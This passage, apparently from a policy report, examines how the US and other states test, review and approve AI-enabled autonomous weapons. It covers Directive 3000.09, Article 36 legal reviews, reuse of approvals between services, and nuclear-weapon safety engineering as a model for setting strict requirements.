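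Keeping the supplier out can also delay the response to a fault. Suppose the company discovers that its recogniser labels snow-covered ambulances as launchers. If the company could switch the recogniser off remotely, it could stop the attacks within minutes. Under NSPM-11 it needs the government's approval, so the government needs somebody on duty who understands the company's warning and has the authority to act on it.

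### How much of this does the United States have?

The United States has more money, test ranges and AI companies than almost any other state, but its oversight of military AI is thin in places. In October 2026 GAO, the congressional watchdog, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. According to the review, the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February, and GAO surveyed officials about ten of them, including automatic target recognition.

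KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* says that six of the ten officials reported their teams had identified risks in operational use. This is reassuring if anything, because a team that has found no risks may not have looked for them. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

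Ten projects are too few to describe the other 368, and GAO did not pick them at random. Even in a random sample, three "don't knows" in ten would be consistent with any true share from about 7 to 65 per cent. The staffing figures are more reliable. In February, the division that supports responsible AI across the Pentagon had filled three of its ten posts, or one person for every 126 uses of AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of 64 planned efforts remained incomplete in April, and that the council where officials share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. With so many vacancies in the division, a project team with a question may find nobody to ask. The vacancies do not show that any particular weapon is unsafe, because the division advises and trains people rather than testing weapons.

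The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fill the posts and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October. An earlier recommendation to decide who will identify its AI workforce, and by when, also remains open, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

Independent testing has shrunk too. Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut the operational test office to 46 people, about half its earlier staff, on the grounds that many of its functions were redundant. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so testing continues, but fewer outsiders now check it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. A Senate committee's draft law would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous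 weapons work against enemies who adapt, and would create a central record of failures and near misses. Congress has yet to settle the budget or the draft law, but the office could hardly take on more work with a third of its funding.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 improved the rules on software records. Software teams must now record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test code. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that teams must treat AI-written code as unverified, and that a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. If engineers later find that a coding model makes a particular mistake, the records will help them find the other programs it was used on.

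Human approval may be harder to sustain. If an AI agent changes 4,000 safety-critical lines a day and a careful reviewer gets through 200 an hour, the programme needs 20 hours of review every day. Reviewers would be under pressure to skim, much like a commander with six requests on her screen.

### Do foundation models meet defence standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that foundation models (general-purpose models such as Claude) must meet the same standards as any other part of a defence system, but that developers are weakening those standards.

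Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr held that experts should measure a risk and that society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, comparable with the ordinary risks of daily life, which gave engineers a figure to design for. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that no public body has set such a limit for military AI, so developers have in effect set their own. Like Feakins and colleagues, they also object that developers use safety engineers' terms, including "red-teaming" and "safety case", too loosely.

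Their argument about evidence is persuasive. A safety engineer starts from a stated use, and a foundation model has none until a buyer chooses one. The buyer therefore can't infer from a high score on a general examination how often the model will mark the wrong clinic on a commander's map. Their complaint about AI's "persistent lack of performance" is less convincing now, because models have improved greatly since 2025. But somebody still has to measure even a better model's error rate for the buyer's use.

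Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a standard, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The British air-safety guidance on AI leans towards using it. Suppose 20 crews and 20 copies of the example aircraft each mistake one ambulance in 1,000 for a launcher. The crews' mistakes will be scattered over months. The aircraft share one recogniser, so if the enemy drives ambulances under a new type of netting, all 20 may fail on the same morning. Comparing average error rates would miss that difference. The comparison with people is still worth making, though it isn't sufficient on its own, because a commander who can send either a crewed or an uncrewed escort needs to know which one kills fewer civilians.

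Officials who favour faster adoption reply that delay also harms people. Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly posed a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do exactly what people intend. The White House argues that AI can protect troops and make strikes precise enough to spare civilians. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that the arms race is unproven and that hurried adoption would give China weaknesses to exploit.

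Whether Hegseth is right may depend on the use. If a model that schedules aircraft maintenance saves thousands of hours and makes an occasional mistake that a mechanic corrects, waiting for a perfect one would be foolish. But when a model is the last safeguard against a missile hitting a clinic, his comparison requires an estimate of how often the model fails, and only assurance work can supply one. GAO rejects the idea that care and speed conflict. It describes responsible practices as a way to give troops reason to trust AI, so that they adopt it quickly.

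### Buying from abroad

Most states will buy autonomous weapons or the models inside them from somebody else. NSPM-11 does little to help them. It calls for the State Department to plan how to share findings about threatening foreign AI with allies, but does not provide them with American test records or models. Its ban on outside control also protects only the United States. If Norway or Japan wrote the same clause into a contract for the example aircraft, the American supplier would have to give up its ability to disable the aircraft, and Washington would have to approve the sale on those terms.

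A dispute between the Pentagon and an AI supplier can also harm a foreign buyer that has no part in it. Suppose an ally's version of the aircraft uses Claude to turn spoken orders into tasks, and the Pentagon then excludes Claude, so the manufacturer replaces it in every aircraft it builds. The ally must either repeat its tests on the new model or pay to keep an old version that nobody else maintains.

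A buyer without the design can still learn a good deal about the system. If the supplier lets it run the recogniser on its own pictures, the buyer can photograph its ambulances on local roads in winter and keep those pictures secret. To support a limit of one error in 100, it needs 299 independent encounters without an error. A small air force could collect that many in a few weeks, but it could not collect enough to support a limit of one in 10,000. The buyer can also build its own release circuit to enforce limits on area and time, but the supplier must agree to let it be installed in the aircraft.

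Britain and Australia have a partial arrangement of this kind for the F-35 fighter. Their own staff work at a shared laboratory on an American air base in Florida, where they prepare the data files that help the aircraft identify radars. The two countries control an important part of what the aircraft recognises, but not the software that uses the files, and they depend on access to the base.

Allies can also save each other work if they exchange trial records as well as certificates, because a buyer can't check the results from a certificate alone. Suppose an ally reports 30,000 clean trials of the recogniser, and the buyer picks 300 at random and checks the original pictures. If the ally scored even 1 per cent of its trials wrongly, the buyer has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the mistakes.

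How far the records carry over depends on what they measure:

| Evidence from an ally | Where it still applies | What the buyer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Proof and flight tests of the altitude floor | Almost anywhere, for the same aircraft | Effects of its own missiles' weight, and its own terrain map |
| Tests of the recogniser | Places and vehicles like those in the tests | Error rates on its own vehicles, roads and weather |
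| Exercises with commanders | Commanders with the same training and displays | Its own commanders' miss rate |
| Ranking of limits, such as border before hillside | Nowhere automatically | A decision by its own government |

A close ally with similar terrain might therefore accept nearly all of the engineering evidence and check only a sample. It would still have to rank the limits for itself, because it would itself have to deal with the neighbour afterwards.

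## How do states decide whether to field an autonomous weapon?

Even a state that can judge the evidence for itself needs a rule about who decides and what they must see first. The United States has published one of the most detailed such rules, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. It requires three senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development begins, and three to approve them again before troops can use them. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

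### Which weapons need senior review

Whether a weapon needs this review depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it, so the same aircraft may need review for one use but not for another.

| How the example aircraft is meant to work | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The commander selects each launcher before the aircraft fires | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The aircraft shoots down missiles fired at the fighter, and the commander can stop it | Operator-supervised defence of a crewed platform | No |
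| The aircraft searches an area and attacks any launcher of two named types | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The example aircraft would need no senior review if a commander approved every attack. It would need one if it also had a mode in which it was meant to choose its own targets, however rarely crews used that mode. The word "intended" matters because some weapons, like the Altius drones, can reportedly do more alone than their users allow. To keep exempt weapons within the terms of their exemption, the Pentagon requires officials to record why each one is exempt, before development and again before fielding, and bars commanders from using or modifying it outside those terms without specific approval.

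The boundary is still unclear in places. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank does not count as a group. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical drone swarm that arrives 20 minutes after scouts spotted a formation, by which time the tanks have scattered. Suppose the example aircraft's commander selects three launchers parked at a farm, and they drive away at 60 kilometres an hour. Twenty minutes later, each could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of the farm, an area of more than 1,250 square kilometres. If the aircraft finds a launcher of the right type there, its pictures may not show whether it is one of the three. An aircraft that attacks anyway is in effect attacking a type of target, which nobody approved it to do. The Pentagon could prevent this by making a selection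 lapse once the aircraft loses track of the vehicles.

The exemption for defence exists because people can't approve each shot when dozens of missiles arrive at once. It covers only operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment, not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify if it were new today. Patriots killed three airmen in 2003, but the exemption depends on what a weapon is meant to hit, and the crews were aiming at missiles. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, but no senior official outside the programme has to ask whether friendly aircraft will be flying nearby.

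### What the reviewers must verify

Before development, the reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. All three must agree. A working group that includes lawyers and testers advises them.

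| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits in time and area | The design keeps to them, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate item |
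| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

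These topics are sensible, but the directive sets no numerical threshold for any of them. Testing must meet a "sufficient standard" for the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and the three officials decide what is sufficient. They could approve an aircraft that attacks a protected object once in 1,000 missions, or insist on once in 10,000. The risk to ambulances is an explicit item only at the first stage, before anyone can measure how often the finished recogniser mislabels one. At the review before fielding, the reviewers would have to raise that risk under testing or law.

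An approval does not cover a later version of the weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. Yet the reviewers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon rapidly. If engineers retrain the recogniser every week, the reviewers, three very busy Pentagon officials, can't examine every version. They could define in advance which changes they accept. For example, an approval might apply in two named regions to any version that mislabels no more than one protected object in 100 on pictures its developers have never seen. It would end as soon as someone added a new type of target. Testers would also have to limit the number of attempts at the picture test.

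In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole, though the waiver covers only the two approvals, not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. But it bypasses the only people who are obliged to look at all the evidence together. Since December 2025, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and state the reason, the weapon and the expected duration (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

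Outsiders know very little about how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. That might mean the armed services were cautious, or that they designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. When asked again after the 2023 revision, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. It must report to Congress each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, so the defence committees should know more than the public.

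### The revision ordered in 2026

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so nobody outside government can tell whether or how the directive has changed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons for it.

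There are good reasons to revise the directive, which applies only to weapon systems. If a language model reads intelligence reports, picks a building and sends its coordinates to a crewed bomber, the bomb is an ordinary guided bomb and the model isn't a weapon, so no senior review takes place even though software chose the target. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. That would bring the model under the directive, but reviewers would have to decide where the chain starts, since a satellite's image-sorting software also affects what gets bombed.

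The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is moving towards autonomous systems, under a revision it approved in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on the future, which says that systems in which a human initiates actions are expected to give way to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that faster warfare and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also says that there are serious moral and legal dilemmas and that clear ethical guidelines are needed, but the doctrine doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

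The official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future, so both can be accurate. In that future, the example aircraft would move from the first row of the earlier table to the third. It would no longer be exempt, and the three officials would have to review it unless the revised directive has changed the categories.

A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against hastily weakening the reviews. Gallego (2026) argues that an accident could lead allied countries to deny the United States access to bases or airspace, and that an enemy might therefore cause one on purpose. This is worrying because an enemy that tricked one aircraft into hitting a village in the host country might get the whole squadron sent home without having to defeat any aircraft. Gallego offers no evidence that any adversary plans this,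 and asks whether the Pentagon has looked into it.

### Congress and the planned command

Some members of Congress want to write the review into law, which would stop a defence secretary from abolishing it by memorandum. The Senate Armed Services Committee included such a provision in its draft of the annual defence bill in June. According to Liang, weapons would have to let operators supervise and stop them, give their controllers enough data to monitor them, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. After a strike on an ambulance, for example, investigators could use those records to see whether the recogniser had mislabelled it or the commander had chosen it. The House version requires the Pentagon to update the directive but lets it decide more of the content.

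Neither version had become law by early December. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 to 212 in July and that the Senate failed to open debate on its version. It also reports that committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start again.

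The Pentagon also plans to put its scattered drone efforts under one new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 7 January as the deadline for sending the president a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) disagrees in part, saying that the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress, but may need new legislation to give it the planned powers over budgets and purchases. The Senate would also have to confirm its commander. The Senate Armed Services Committee would permit a similar command, but Defense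 Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in the final bill as doubtful.

A single command could improve reviews because its staff would see every autonomous weapon and could notice when two programmes have the same fault. But its approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed systems rapidly, and an organisation with that mission should not be the main judge of whether they are ready. According to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary of the Senate bill, the command's head would be the main authority for operational tests of robotic and autonomous systems. If Congress also gives the Pentagon's independent test office its proposed duty to check such weapons, that office will need enough staff to repeat some of the command's tests.

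### Legal review of new weapons

A weapon can pass every technical test and still be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain, Australia, China and Russia are parties. The United States is not, but its rules also require legal reviews. Its directive on autonomous weapons extends them to any modification of such a weapon.

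A reviewing lawyer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For a rifle, the last question is mostly about accuracy, because the soldier decides whom to shoot. If the example aircraft chooses which launchers to attack, its recogniser makes part of that decision, so the lawyer needs to know how often it mistakes an ambulance for a launcher. The treaty gives no acceptable error rate, so she has to judge whether the weapon's rate is lawful. A weapon that hit ambulances as readily as launchers would clearly fail, but one that mislabels one ambulance in 100 might pass for use over an empty plain and fail for use over a city.

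Article 36 works best for a weapon that stays the same. Suppose the recogniser she reviewed mislabels one ambulance in 100, in both snow and desert. Engineers then retrain it with thousands of desert pictures. It now finds 95 per cent of launchers instead of 90, but mislabels six ambulances in 100 in snow. The aircraft looks the same, and anyone who tests it only in the desert will report an improvement. The treaty does not define how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. In its 2006 guide to legal reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross includes weapons modified after passing a review among those that need one. If states applied that to every software update, their lawyers would have a weapon to review every week.

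A weapon's surroundings can change even if its software doesn't. A legal review normally considers the weapon's expected use, so an opinion written for attacks on ships far from land is of little use for attacks in a harbour. The lawyer could allow for changes in both software and surroundings by listing, as in a safety case, the software version, places and error rates on which her opinion depends. She would need the safety case's test results to write such an opinion, and engineers to tell her when something had changed.

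The treaty does not require states to publish their reviews, and no international body inspects them, so a government can announce that it has reviewed a weapon without giving other governments any way to judge how well it did so. Relatively few states are known to have a regular review procedure.

### Britain, Australia, China and Russia

In Britain, who must approve a system depends on how risky it is, whereas in the United States it depends on how autonomous the system is. Under Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, teams assess the ethical risks of an AI project, and the more serious the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. Ministers or the ministry's top officials decide on the most serious cases, while the organisation running the project can approve minor ones. Each major organisation in the ministry also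 has a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. The evidence for approval includes the risk assessment, testing and plans for managing the system throughout its life. Safety certification and the Article 36 review are separate requirements.

For the example aircraft, the two approaches could produce opposite results. If a commander approves every attack, the aircraft is exempt from senior review in the United States. In Britain, an honest assessment could hardly rate it as a minor risk, because it would still be an armed aircraft whose AI proposes people's vehicles as targets. The British approach catches systems that depend on a weak human check, which was the most uncertain part of the protected-object argument. But a team that underrates its project's risk will face a more junior judge. The American trigger is harder to manipulate because it depends on whether the weapon has a mode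 in which it selects targets.

British policy also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", this lets the people approving the weapon decide what is appropriate.

Australia described its approach, called a "system of control", in a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It relies on ordinary controls rather than a special committee for autonomy. These are design standards, testing and certification, an Article 36 review, training, rules of engagement, orders for each operation and a review afterwards. Different people approve different steps, each on the evidence for that step. A mistake at one step can be corrected at another, and the controls continue after the weapon enters service, unlike a single approval when it leaves the factory. But the steps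 may share a weakness. If the testers, the lawyer and the commander all rely on the same incorrect figure for the recogniser's errors, no later step will correct it. Patriot had several of these controls too, and it still shot down the Tornado. An Australian programme would do well to name one person to check that the steps fit together.

China has said more about which weapons it would ban than about how it approves its own. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon must have all five to count, so one that people can abort falls outside the definition. In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, with features like these, and acceptable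 ones, which stay under human control and which people can suspend at any time. The example aircraft could search for its own targets and still be acceptable if its commander could call it back. China has not published a procedure like the American one, which names the approving officials and lists what they must verify. As a party to the Protocol, China has to review new weapons, but outsiders cannot see how it does so.

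Russia holds that existing law is adequate and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes, and it has opposed a binding treaty. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find and strike targets without an operator. Russia has not published any evidence it used to approve the drone.

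Publishing a rule lets outsiders check whether a government has followed it, though a published rule doesn't prove good practice and a secret one may be strict. When an American weapon hits the wrong target, a senator can ask whether the three officials named in the rule approved the weapon and what tests they saw. Outsiders have no equivalent question to ask Russia or China.

### The UN talks

States first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text and that states have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

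The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a text. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries that want a ban, but the United States does not support one. A text acceptable to the United States, China and Russia will probably set only loose limits on the weapons themselves. It might achieve more on procedure, for instance by committing states to review a weapon again after a major software change. A state could accept that commitment without giving up any weapon, though other states would still need a way to check that it complied.

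### Speed and review

Hegseth's memo of September 2026 on counter-drone weapons is the clearest official attempt so far to speed up approvals. It followed a series of unauthorised drone flights over American bases. Besides telling commanders to count delay as a risk, Hegseth gave these instructions, according to ExecutiveGov:

- Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.
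- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials must use approvals, test results and safety measures that another service or agency has already accepted.
- If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials should grant an interim or conditional approval.

The memo covers only counter-drone systems, so it would not apply to the example aircraft. Many of the weapons it does cover would be exempt from senior review because they defend bases under an operator's supervision. For those weapons, most outside scrutiny comes from the safety and legal reviews.

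The case for speed is strong here. Small drones change every few months, and a defence that arrives a year late may face drones it can't stop. Officials also have a reason to be too slow. If a weapon they approved kills someone, investigators will trace the approval to them, but nobody investigates an official for taking eight months to approve a weapon that might have saved a sentry. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesman for the task force that coordinates these weapons, who said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

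The case for review is that some faults stay hidden until someone looks for them. Let $p$ be the probability that a review finds a serious fault that would otherwise reach the field, $L$ the number of lives that the fault would cost, $r$ the lives the weapon would save each month, and $T$ the length of the review in months. On this simple reckoning, the review saves more lives than it costs if

$$pL > rT.$$

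Suppose a counter-drone gun would save one life a month, and a review has a one in ten chance of finding a fault that would kill 20 people. The review would save two lives on average. If it takes four months, the delay loses four lives, so it would be better to field the gun at once. If it takes one month, the delay loses one life, so the review is worth doing. A ten-day review loses about a third of a life on average, so it is worth doing if the chance of finding such a fault is more than one in 60.

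This supports Hegseth's aim of shortening reviews rather than abolishing them, as long as the shorter review still finds faults. Ten days may be plenty for a lawyer to review a net launcher similar to one she approved last year. They are too few for her to commission trials of a new learned recogniser, but the ten days start only when she has the information she needs. If she can insist on seeing error rates for ambulances or light aircraft before they start, the deadline does little harm. If the programme's staff decide when her file is complete, she may have to give an opinion on evidence she considers inadequate.

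By the same inequality, the example aircraft should get a longer review. If the aircraft crossed the border of a nuclear-armed state, $L$ could be enormous, and even a small chance of finding the fault would justify months of delay.

The memo also changes the incentives for officials. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Recording the risks of delay is useful, but if only refusals create a record of risk, tired officials will tend to approve. Requiring officials to sign a short statement for approvals as well, naming the most serious remaining hazard, would correct this bias with little extra work.

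### Can one service rely on another's approval?

Repeating identical tests wastes time, and the department's rule against it is sensibly limited. According to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the rule applies only when the system, configuration and use case are the same and no material change has created a new risk. But somebody has to check for new risks, and that is a large part of a safety review.

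Some differences are obvious. Strong radio waves can set off certain explosives, so a jammer that is safe at an army camp may be dangerous on the deck of a ship loaded with missiles. Any safety officer would treat the ship as a different use. Other differences are easier to miss. Suppose the Army approves a counter-drone gun for a desert base where one light aircraft passes each week. If the gun's recogniser mistakes one light aircraft in 1,000 for a drone, it will make one such mistake in about 19 years. The Air Force then installs the same gun, in the same configuration and for the same purpose, at a base near a city where 100 light aircraft pass every day. The recogniser now makes about 36 mistakes a year, 700 times as many as in the desert, and the gun's operators have to catch every one.

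The recogniser's error rate may change too. Suppose the Army ran 1,000 trials, with these results:

| Conditions | Army trials | Errors | Share of time at the Army base | Share of time at a Navy port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 900 | 1 in 1,000 (estimated) | 90% | 40% |
| Haze | 100 | 5 in 100 | 10% | 60% |

The overall error rate at the Army base is

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.0059,$$

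or about 0.6 per cent. At the port it is

$$0.4 \times 0.001 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.0304,$$

or about 3 per cent. If the Army shares its results for each kind of weather, the Navy can make this calculation without firing a shot. If the Army shares only a certificate with the figure of 0.6 per cent, the Navy will underestimate its error rate by a factor of five.

The Navy's figure is also uncertain, despite the Army's 1,000 trials, because it depends mostly on the 100 trials in haze. Five errors in 100 are consistent with a true error rate in haze of about 1.6 to 11 per cent, which puts the overall rate at the port between 1 and 7 per cent. The Navy could narrow the range by running more trials in haze, without repeating the 900 in clear air. It cannot calculate an error rate for conditions that the Army never tested, such as sea spray on the camera.

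The second service can therefore reuse findings about the weapon itself, such as whether its ammunition survives being dropped, and lists of hazards, which are useful anywhere. The task force's planned store of shared hazard assessments and safety measures should help with both. To judge how the weapon will perform at its own base, the service needs the original results, sorted by condition, and a count of what the weapon will encounter there. Meanwhile, it could issue one of the memo's interim approvals for clear weather only and extend it to haze after running its own trials.

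An approval under the directive on autonomous weapons does not extend to surroundings that differ substantially from those the reviewers considered, whereas under the memo an earlier safety review stands unless a change creates a new risk. The memo's rule will usually be right for a net launcher and will save months. The directive's rule is safer when a learned recogniser determines what is a target, because recognisers often fail in new places without any outward sign, and a new risk may go unnoticed until an aircraft is wrecked.

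## What does nuclear weapons practice show about the strictest requirements?

Nuclear weapons have to meet the strictest safety requirements of any weapon. An American one must always detonate on its target when the president has authorised it, and must never detonate otherwise. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, insiders call this the "always/never rule". Engineers have worked since the 1950s on ways to justify the "never" half of the rule, and some of their methods would suit the example aircraft.

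### Why "always" and "never" conflict

A switch that blocks an accidental detonation can also block an intended one if it sticks. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted to add safety sensors to missile warheads. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable, Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*.

The Army was right that every device adds a way to fail, but the added chance of failure is small. Suppose each switch has a one in 1,000 chance of sticking when the crew gives the correct command, and the same chance of letting power through in an accident. The weapon can detonate only if every switch lets power through.

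| Independent switches | Weapon fails when ordered to work | Weapon detonates in an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Each extra switch adds a thousandth to the first risk and divides the second by a thousand. But the second risk falls that much only if one accident cannot defeat several switches at once. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs came down by parachute, much as it would have in an attack. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms. Only a low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives.

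### The Walske criteria

Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set numerical limits in 1968:

- **Normal conditions.** In ordinary storage and operation, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- **Accidents.** In a crash, a fire or other abnormal conditions, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.
- **One-point safety.** If the high explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear explosion must be below one in a million. (Today's rules count anything above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.)

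The first two limits apply until the weapon receives its arming signals, so they do not cover a mistaken order to use it. The Department of Energy order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (5 August 2026) keeps the same numbers.

The accident limit assumes that an accident has happened. Before 1968, some agencies multiplied the risk by the chance of an accident, so a design could look safer because analysts expected few crashes. An authority could similarly limit the chance that the example aircraft releases a missile without authorisation once the AI's computer has failed.

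Nobody could test a weapon to these limits, since supporting a limit of one in a million would take about three million accidents without a detonation. The United States had more than 30 nuclear weapon accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. Even if all of them had been relevant, thirty accidents without a detonation would support a limit of only about one in ten. The accidents were also poor evidence about later weapons, because crews kept the nuclear core of the early bombs separate until shortly before use.

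Around 1968, Sandia's safety engineers began to study how components behave in fires and crashes. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts forced switches shut. The engineers displayed the remains in a "burned board room" for managers and visiting officials. They then designed a system that depends on a few parts whose behaviour in an accident they could predict.

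### Strong links, weak links and unique signals

The design is based on four principles. The first is isolation, in which a barrier encloses the parts needed for detonation and keeps out electrical energy, including lightning.

The weapon must still let the right signal in, so the second principle, incompatibility, requires that signal to be unlike anything an accident can produce. Many older bombs had a switch that ran on 28 volts from the aircraft, which a loose wire could supply. A strong link is a tough mechanical switch that responds only to a unique signal, a particular pattern of long and short pulses. *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons*, a Sandia report, describes the signal's purpose as "an unambiguous communication of intent". Random pulses would match a 20-pulse pattern about once in a million attempts. But accidents seldom produce random pulses,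 so engineers also check that the pattern doesn't resemble natural signals. A wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position, so stray pulses have only one chance to match.

No barrier survives every fire, so engineers add inoperability through weak links. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early, for instance because it contains a material with a low melting point. Engineers try to place it beside the strong link so that both heat up together.

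The last principle is independence. A modern weapon has two strong links with different signals, and they work like this in intended use:

1. A person enters the first signal, which the weapon does not store, and the first strong link lets power through.
2. The weapon's sensors detect the expected flight path, such as a missile's climb out of the atmosphere and return. They supply the second signal, and the second strong link lets power through.
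3. The power can now reach the parts that cause detonation.

In a fire, stray voltages do not match either signal, so both strong links stay shut or lock. A fire hot enough to destroy the strong links will already have melted the weak link, so the weapon can no longer detonate.

Engineers meet the limit of one failure in a million accidents by combining two independent safety subsystems that each fail in one accident in 1,000. A laboratory can test whether one subsystem meets that rate, at least under the conditions it chooses. But if a shared cause defeats both subsystems in one accident in 100,000, the total failure rate is 11 times the limit. Engineers argue against shared causes mainly from physics, such as a known melting point. That argument could still be wrong, and Weaver points out that engineers in the 1950s also believed their designs were safe.

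### Two people and two departments

Under the two-person rule, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised step.

The second person is much less useful if both rely on the same poor information. In the example aircraft's safety case, haze or netting caused seven in eight of the recogniser's errors, and the commander missed 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, or 80 per cent overall. Suppose a second officer judges the same pictures separately and is equally good at it. The chance that both miss an error is

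$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 0.9^2 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.71.$$

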